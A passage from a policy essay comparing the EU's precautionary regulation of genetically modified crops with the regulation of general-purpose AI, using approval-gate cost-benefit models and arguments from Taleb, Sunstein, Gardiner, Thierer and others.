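The Breakthrough Institute writes that EU policy has "undoubtedly" discouraged other countries from growing modified crops, because they fear losing aid or trade. The best-known case is Zambia, which refused American maize as food aid during a food shortage in 2002, partly to protect its exports to Europe. Kenya banned imports of modified food in 2012 after Séralini's study of NK603, and kept the ban until 2022, although the journal withdrew the paper in 2013.

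Many poorer countries have also accepted modified cotton and refused modified food, as one would expect if they worried about European shoppers. India grows Bt cotton almost everywhere but has blocked Bt aubergine since 2010. Indian farmers export few aubergines to Europe, though, so opposition at home was a bigger reason for that decision. Burkina Faso gave up Bt cotton because its fibres were too short for the cotton trade. *Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate* describes several African governments revising their rules as evidence on the crops accumulates, and Nigeria has since approved a Bt cowpea. European rules probably slowed adoption in Africa, but nobody has reliably estimated by how much.

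European livestock routinely eat modified crops. The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soya meal a year, mostly from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where nearly all soya is modified. Shops do not have to label meat, milk or eggs from animals fed on modified crops. European farmers lose the chance to grow these crops, while much of the herbicide used on them, and any harm it does to rivers and babies, remains in South America.

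### What strict rules did for public trust

Supporters of the European rules can answer that strict approval and labelling were needed to get people to trust food regulators again, so illness avoided is the wrong measure of them. British ministers had assured people for years that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed young people. That autumn the first cargoes of modified American soya arrived, mixed with ordinary beans and unlabelled. Officials said there was no evidence of harm, but they had said the same about beef and been wrong. The EU set up EFSA in 2002 largely to restore trust as well.

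Surveys show little sign that people became more comfortable with modified food. Support fell between 1996 and 1999, while governments were blocking approvals. The EU tightened its rules on approval and labelling in 2003, but in its 2010 Eurobarometer survey opponents of modified food still outnumbered supporters by three to one. In another Eurobarometer, the share of people worried about modified ingredients rose from 62% in 2005 to 66% in 2010. Americans had lighter rules, but more of them also thought modified food unsafe (38%) than safe (27%) in a Pew survey published in 2020.

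These surveys can't show what Europeans would have thought under looser rules. Strict rules may have increased suspicion, because governments publicly voted against the scientists' advice on each application. Better evidence comes from Vermont, which briefly required labels on modified food in 2016. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) compared attitudes there with those in the rest of the United States and found that opposition fell by 19%. Labels let shoppers decide for themselves, while few people ever see an EFSA opinion.

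### Feared harms and ordinary ones in AI

European legislators mainly feared that modified food would make people ill and that modified plants would spread, and the rules guarded against both. The damage came instead from millions of farmers making the same sensible choice, and the same damage occurs with conventional crops.

AI rules could leave the same gap, because the tests cover one model at a time and some harms appear only when everyone relies on the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically that competing employers who all screen applicants with the same algorithm can end up hiring worse people overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. The crops' good health record is no evidence about the four risks that developers must always assess under the EU's Code of Practice, and concern about those risks may be better founded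 than the fear of modified maize.

Testing the algorithm before release would not reveal this problem, just as testing a crop in one field would not have revealed resistant weeds. The AI Act can impose extra duties on a developer when its AI is widely used, but none of these duties works like a refuge. A comparable rule might require hospitals or banks to keep a second system that works differently.

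## When waiting for evidence pays, and whether general-purpose AI meets the conditions

Europe kept out genetically modified crops that proved safe to eat, while America allowed PFAS that turned out to be harmful. A government that must decide before the evidence arrives can't know which of these mistakes it is about to make. But it can work out how large a possible harm must be to justify waiting, and that threshold depends heavily on how good its approval system is.

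### A model of an approval gate

Suppose a new product would bring a benefit B every year for L years and has a probability p of also causing a harm H, measured in the same units. If the company releases the product now, the expected value is B×L − p×H.

Now suppose the government puts a gate in the way. Officials take T years to test the product. They catch a share s of harmful products and wrongly block a share f of safe ones, so the share that gets through is q = (1−p)(1−f) + p(1−s). Those products bring benefits for only L−T years, and the harmful ones that officials missed still do their harm. The gate is better than immediate release when:

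p×s×H > B×[L − (L−T)×q]

The left side is the harm that the gate prevents on average, and the right side is the benefit that it costs.

Suppose a product has a useful life of 20 years and a 5% chance of being harmful. If testing takes two years, catches 80% of harmful products and blocks 10% of safe ones, then q, the probability that the product is approved, is 0.865, and the gate loses 4.43 years of benefit on average. The gate prevents 4% of H on average, so H must exceed about 111 years of benefit for the gate to be worthwhile. Of the 4.43 years lost, 1.9 come from blocking safe products, 1.7 from the delay, and the rest from blocking harmful products that would also have brought benefits.

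| Type of gate | Delay | Harmful products caught | Safe products blocked | Harm needed, in years of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good gate | 2 years | 80% | 10% | 111 |
| Same, but faster | 3 months | 80% | 10% | 73 |
| Same, but with no false alarms | 2 years | 80% | 0% | 68 |
| Same, but with weaker tests | 2 years | 40% | 10% | 204 |
| Slow gate that rarely says yes | 13 years | 80% | 90% | 482 |
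| Outright ban | – | 100% | 100% | 400 |

The slow gate resembles the EU's system for approving crops for planting, with its 13-year wait over the Amflora potato. In this example, a government would always do better either to release the product or to ban it, because the slow gate gives up nearly all the benefits and still lets through a fifth of the harmful products. The good gate is better than both release and a ban when the harm is worth between about 111 and 1,557 years of benefit. Above that, a ban is better, because the 1% chance that a harmful product gets through outweighs the benefits of the safe ones.

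Arguments about precaution usually concern p and H, which nobody knows well. Officials have much more control over T, s and f, which make a large difference. A legislature that sets up a gate without paying for enough reviewers may get a worse result than either of the simple alternatives would give.

### Learning and irreversibility

The gate model assumes that evidence comes only from official tests and that nobody can withdraw a product once it is out. In 1974 economists studied decisions where evidence arrives over time. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land, and Claude Henry considered irreversible decisions more generally. A government can postpone development but can't undo it, so leaving the land wild has an extra value, called option value, if the government expects to learn more.

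*Precaution and the Precautionary Principle*, a 2025 encyclopedia entry by Purnhagen and Wesseler, sets out a two-period version. Suppose that introducing a crop costs 100 and is irreversible. The crop brings 120 in the first year. In the second year it is equally likely to bring 300 or do 200 of damage, and money next year is worth 0.9 of money today. Introducing the crop now is worth −100 + 120 + 0.9 × (150 − 100) = 65. A government that waits a year, learns which case it is in and introduces the crop only in the good case can expect 0.9 × 0.5 × (300 − 100) = 90. Waiting is better, even though introducing the crop now is also profitable on average.

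If the damage were 100 instead of 200, introducing the crop now would be worth 110 and the government should not wait. The size of the good outcome doesn't affect the choice, because raising it from 300 to 1,000 would add 315 to the value of both options. Economists call this the bad news principle, because only the possible loss can justify waiting.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the government cannot withdraw the crop after bad news. If it could, introducing the crop now would be worth 155, and waiting would only lose a year's benefit. The second is that the news will arrive whether or not anyone plants the crop. If people can learn about a product only by using it, a government that waits will know no more next year than it does today.

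Even when learning is certain, it doesn't always justify more caution now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a substance whose damage depends on the total that people consume over two periods, as with a pollutant that builds up. They compared two societies that face the same risk, one of which expects better science before the second period. That society has a reason to consume more now, because it will make better decisions later and so expects to be richer, but it also has a reason to consume less, because it may receive very bad news.

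Caution is the better choice only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much more they save when their future becomes less certain. For a utility function v, which gives the satisfaction people get from each level of consumption, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′ and absolute prudence is −v‴/v″. In a common family of these functions, relative risk aversion is a constant γ, and the ratio of prudence to risk aversion is (γ+1)/γ, which exceeds 2 only when γ is below 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so they do not show whether real societies meet the condition.

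In their simulation with γ = 0.5, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 units to 4. Consumption fell below 2 when they also assumed that released pollution could not be removed. With γ = 2 and without that assumption, better information increased consumption. The rule holds only for certain utility functions or for simple risks, such as small risks or those with only two possible outcomes. In a separate book chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to keep options open under uncertainty has a "weak economic basis" after accounting for these other effects. A government that cites expected learning as a reason to keep options open therefore needs to show either that the harm is irreversible or that its citizens have the right attitude to risk, which is much harder to show.

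Purnhagen and Wesseler believe that Europe's delay on modified crops is unjustified. They conclude that the evidence on maize, sugar beet and a disease-resistant banana shows far less irreversible harm than would justify waiting. They estimate the benefits forgone on modified maize at more than €200 million a year, and note that benefits can also be irreversible, as when farmers spray less pesticide or release less carbon dioxide. Their claim that irreversible costs remain speculative is too generous to the crops, since weeds that resist glyphosate are still a problem in American fields. But those costs fell mainly on farmers, and waiting would not have revealed them, because the weeds evolved resistance as farmers used the herbicide.

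### The ruin argument

Nassim Taleb, a risk scholar and former options trader, thinks the whole calculation is wrong for some products. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) distinguish between harm, which a system can recover from, and ruin, which it can't. A gambler who loses all his money can't win it back, because he has nothing left to bet.

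Repeated small risks of ruin add up. If each new product has a one-in-10,000 chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving 10,000 products is about 37%, and for 50,000 it is less than 1%. Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts for ever. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero exceeds every finite benefit. They would therefore require whoever proposes an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe, but only where the possible harm is both global and irreversible.

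Taleb and colleagues apply this rule to modified crops but not to small amounts of nuclear power, because a reactor accident, though it can be terrible, is local and well studied by engineers. They argue that modified crops "have the propensity to spread uncontrollably", cross with wild plants and enter almost everyone's diet. Traditional breeders make changes slowly and locally, so a bad variety dies out before it spreads, but an engineered crop can cover much of a continent within a few years. Taleb and colleagues are not reassured by decades without disaster, since surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the next one safe.

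In *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle*, the agricultural economist Lusk (2014) compares the argument by Taleb and colleagues to an experiment without a control group, because it treats conventional farming as safe when the relevant question is how much risk engineering adds. He also notes that, by the same reasoning, a modified crop will inevitably bring an enormous benefit one day. Taleb and colleagues can reply that a benefit can't revive a civilisation that has already ended, but they have no good answer to the missing control group, because conventional crops also suffer epidemics and become invasive.

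The philosopher Giovanni Tagliabue attacks the biology in Taleb's argument in *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015). Breeders can produce the same trait by engineering or by mutagenesis, as with the potatoes that lack one type of starch, and he asks why only the engineered one should threaten the planet. The Genetic Literacy Project campaigns for biotechnology, but the point is sound, as the weedkiller-tolerant crops made by three different methods show. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' website, described the mathematics as rigorous but too absolute and the biology as naive. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) was generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective, though he didn't agree with everything Taleb writes.

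The mathematics also has problems. Ruin becomes certain only if the risk from each new product stays high enough. If people learn from each product and the risk halves every time, starting at one in 10,000, the total never exceeds one in 5,000. Treating ruin as infinitely costly also doesn't help people choose when every option carries some chance of ruin. A pandemic could end civilisation, and an engineered vaccine might prevent it, so both using and refusing genetic engineering would have an infinite expected cost. The sensible response is to choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin, but that requires the probability estimates that the argument was meant to avoid.

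The ruin argument fits AI better than it fits maize. Nobody has described a plausible way for a maize variety to end civilisation, whereas AI developers already have to assess whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. Each generation of models is also more capable than the last, so the risk from each release may be rising.

### The objection that precaution forbids everything

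Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks without proof of safety forbids them all. Approving Golden Rice might have unknown effects on health, and refusing it leaves some children blind. The principle appears to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Sunstein blames this partly on fear of losses and a mistaken belief that nature is benign. Wiener and Rogers made a similar point about requiring proof that a regulation is safe.

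Taleb and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't need nature to be benign, only to have a long record of avoiding ruin. They answer the charge of paralysis by limiting the precautionary principle to risks of ruin. It therefore doesn't apply to crossing the road, where a mistake risks one life and doesn't spread to everybody else. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophe. *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, by Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, also rejects the claim that the principle is absolutist.

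The philosopher Stephen Gardiner made the limits more exact in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), borrowing from John Rawls. A government should choose the option with the least bad worst case only if:

- it has no reliable probabilities;
- it cares little about what it could gain above that worst case;
- the other options could lead to outcomes that it can't accept;
- those outcomes are realistic.

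The hardest of Gardiner's conditions for AI to meet is that people care little about the gains they would give up. Nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe, and most people would find one unacceptable, but many care a great deal about what AI might bring, especially new medicines. The conditions therefore support blocking a release when the alternative is to keep using a slightly weaker model, but they give much less support to giving up AI for good. People who fear a hostile country taking the lead in AI also believe that restricting it might lead to catastrophe. If both options carry that risk, limiting precaution to catastrophes doesn't help to choose between them.

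### Which AI mistakes are correctable

Policy analyst Adam Thierer has made the fullest case for letting developers release AI by default. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) recommended that governments let innovation continue unless somebody made a compelling case that it would seriously harm society, and deal with problems later. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), Thierer argues that people learn to improve products through trial and error, so rules that prevent trials also prevent learning. He adds that prior restrictions can miss important harms because some appear only in use. He prefers lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection law, and cites a Deloitte survey which found that 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated.

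American regulators' failure to prevent resistant weeds supports much of this, as do the rules on chemicals and crops that stayed in force after the reasons for them had gone. Thierer also uses Golden Rice as an example, but in *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (Technology Liberation Front, 2019) he says he does not reject all pre-emptive regulation. His 2022 essay accepts strict precaution for harms that are, among other things, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and mentions autonomous weapons.

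The best reply to Thierer relies on that exception. Trial and error works when people can correct the errors. A developer can correct a model on its own servers within hours, so his default is right for most of what such a model does. But nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, or bring back people killed by a pathogen that it helped to make. Nor can a developer take back instructions that a closed model has already given someone. Thierer would probably agree in principle, but he asks for strong evidence that the harm is coming, and for rare catastrophes such evidence may not exist until afterwards.

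### How a general-purpose model differs from a chemical or a seed

A solvent's toxicity does not change after the EPA reviews it, and a seed's genes stay nearly the same from one field to the next, but a model can gain abilities after its review as people add better prompts and tools. A crop can spread without help, since wind carries its pollen. A model's weights usually spread because somebody copies them, but copying takes minutes, while a crop needs a growing season to spread.

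Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that policymakers designed many tools for AI systems that do one job. An auditor can check a hiring tool for bias by examining its hiring decisions, but no similar set of decisions covers a model that also writes code and answers medical questions. Nakao (2025), in *Accountability of Generative AI*, argues that rules written for each use can't capture the general risk of the technology. Countries regulate particular uses of nuclear energy, such as weapons, and also have broad agreements on managing the technology and its waste. Nakao would like ordinary citizens to help decide which AI risks are acceptable.

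General-purpose models also repeat the same failure in many places. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use different systems, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. About ten will fail each day, and the others can take their patients. If all 1,000 use the same model, and a fault in it affects every copy, the average is still ten failures a day. But now every hospital fails on one day in 100, on average, and none fails on the other 99, so averages from ordinary days would give no warning. Taleb and colleagues describe this effect when they say that interdependence makes extreme losses more likely.

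A low error rate can also produce many errors when a model is widely used. A model that gave dangerous advice once in 100,000 answers would do so 10,000 times a day if people asked it a billion questions a day. But a developer that fixes the fault on its servers fixes it for everyone who uses the model there, while a solvent manufacturer cannot so quickly correct a million cans it has already sold. One careful test before release also protects users in every industry, so testing costs very little per use. These features favour testing general-purpose models before release and keeping the ability to change them afterwards.

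### Whether waiting teaches anything

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply the economics of learning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but might be misused, and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Without regulation, companies adopt it too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage, and a policy that treats every industry alike is generally not enough to correct this.

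This is a better argument for limits on risky uses than for keeping models off the market, since a government can let software firms use a model while power stations wait. One objection is that people learn about misuse mostly from use, so if nobody has access to a model, waiting will reveal little about how criminals might exploit it. Thierer's point about trial and error applies here too. The objection is weaker for dangers that experts can test in private, such as whether a model can find weaknesses in power-station software.

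Precaution can help governments learn if they use the delay to gather evidence. The Belfer Center's *Between Risk and Precaution* welcomes the view that the EU's crop policy is a framework for learning rather than obstruction. The British split-field trials of weedkiller-tolerant crops fit that description, because they revealed an effect on wildlife before farmers had planted the crops widely. But field trials collapsed during the standstill on approvals, so Europeans learned about modified crops mostly from American farms.

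Regulators could make the same mistake with an AI gate if they kept models waiting. Evaluators can learn a lot about a model in three months if they have full access and can see how a limited group uses it, but they would learn much less in the following two years as their tests went out of date. The Hastings Center's *“Off Ramps Rather than Barricades” in Governance of Emerging Technologies* describes a similar idea for gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population. Gregory Kaebnick and others argued in *Science* that precaution can be consistent with support for research. For AI, this approach would mean stages at which developers must stop if a test goes badly.

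Demanding evidence before regulating can itself prevent learning. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In their view, a government that wants evidence-based policy should first require companies to produce evidence, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would help. The EPA had a similar problem under the old TSCA, because it needed evidence that a chemical might be harmful before it could require companies to test it.

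In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue instead that rules should rest on a scientific understanding of how much risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it, so that governments don't spend their effort on the wrong dangers. Famous cases of missed harm, such as tobacco, are also poor evidence of how often regulators raise false alarms. But the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Bommasani and colleagues also want more research and more openness from companies, and a duty to test and report costs far less than a ban if the fear turns out to be unfounded.

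### Who should have to prove it

Some legal scholars would go further and make developers prove that their products are acceptable. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose that companies obtain a licence before they deploy high-risk systems. A company would have to show that its system was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that lawsuits come too late and that many victims never get a remedy.

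The case for this proposal is the same as for REACH's data requirements, but the standard of proof matters more than who has to meet it. No company can prove that a model which answers millions of different questions is always accurate. If officials applied the rule literally, they would block nearly every safe system, and the licence would work like the slow gate. The proposal makes more sense for particular uses, where a hospital or employer can say how much error it will accept. For the model itself, a workable rule would require a developer to show that certain dangerous abilities are absent or that its safeguards hold.

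Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They consider any risk above zero enough to trigger this duty. International lawyers disagree about whether the principle has that status, and every option may carry some risk above zero. The duty also doesn't tell a state which measure to choose. Druzin and colleagues are right that no treaty addresses extinction, but their claim that existing initiatives ignore the threat is too strong, since the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess loss of human control.

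### What a delay would cost

If an AI model has a useful life of only two years, a two-year review eliminates all of its benefit. But people can use the old model while they wait for the new one, so the relevant B is how much better the new model is, which is much less than the value of AI as a whole.

Suppose a new model is worth $10 billion a year more than the one it replaces and has a two-year life. Suppose also that a 90-day gate catches 80% of dangerous models and blocks 10% of safe ones. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000, the gate is worthwhile when the catastrophe would cost more than about $5 trillion. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, so a pandemic of that size would justify the gate. If the chance is one in 10,000, the catastrophe would have to cost more than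 $53 trillion, and a pandemic of that size would justify the gate only if the value placed on the lives lost made up the difference. Nobody can tell which of these probabilities is closer to the truth, so the estimate can't settle the argument. It does suggest that a short gate can be justified without extreme assumptions, and that a long one is hard to justify under any assumptions.

Writers who compare AI with modified crops draw opposite conclusions. A Stanford-listed essay, *Genetically Modified Organisms*, calls the crops a "precautionary tale". It opens by describing a promising technology, mostly from American companies, that scientists consider safe but others fear could cause planet-wide catastrophe. This description fits both AI and modified crops. The losses from delaying Golden Rice and driving crop research out of Europe make the essay's warning serious. *Go Mobilize*, an essay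 on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats European protests against the crops as a model for a movement to pause AI, and notes that small protests attracted much attention.

The best reply to the Stanford comparison is that experts disagree about AI. In a 2022 survey cited by Druzin and colleagues, over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Crop scientists have never held a similar view of modified maize. Caution has also worked better in some countries than in Europe. IDM's *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* proposes Australia's Gene Technology Regulator as a model for AI. The regulator must license a modified crop before anyone can grow it commercially, yet nearly all Australian cotton is modified. This suggests that the European deadlock came from politicians voting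 on each crop, not from requiring approval.

### Rivals who don't wait

The gate model assumes that a blocked product does no harm. If a rival elsewhere releases an equally dangerous product, part of the harm happens anyway. In the 20-year product example, the good gate was worthwhile only if the harm equaled at least 111 years of benefit. If half the harm would happen regardless, that threshold rises to about 220 years. Blocking the product may also sacrifice less benefit, because users can buy the rival's product, but the profits then go to the rival.

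Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when pollution is global. A company that waits bears the whole cost of waiting, while everybody benefits from the added safety. Countries have the same incentive not to wait, and Druzin and colleagues see it in the competition between American laboratories and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. This condition counts most heavily against precaution in AI. When Europe refused to grow modified maize, farmers in Iowa who planted it did not put Europeans at risk, but an American approval requirement for AI models would not protect Americans from a pathogen that somebody designed with a Chinese model.

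How strong this objection is depends on the harm. Bad medical advice, manipulation and failures in hospitals affect the people who use a model, so a country can protect its own users whatever its rivals do. Even for global harms, blocking a model has some value if a rival takes, say, six months to reach the same dangerous ability and governments use that time to fix vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines. *AI Governance Needs Radical Optionality*, a July 2026 essay in the *Policy & Regulation* section of AI Frontiers, argues that governments should invest now in the capacity to govern advanced AI later. That investment has option value even if a government never blocks a model, because trained evaluators and working relationships with developers take years to build.

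The number of rivals also matters. Thousands of companies make chemicals and anyone can plant a seed, but only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models, and most of them are in two countries. An agreement among so few would be easier to reach and to check than one covering solvents, but it would cover only the most capable models. Once training becomes cheap enough for many developers to build models with the same abilities, rules limited to the frontier would no longer hold those developers back.
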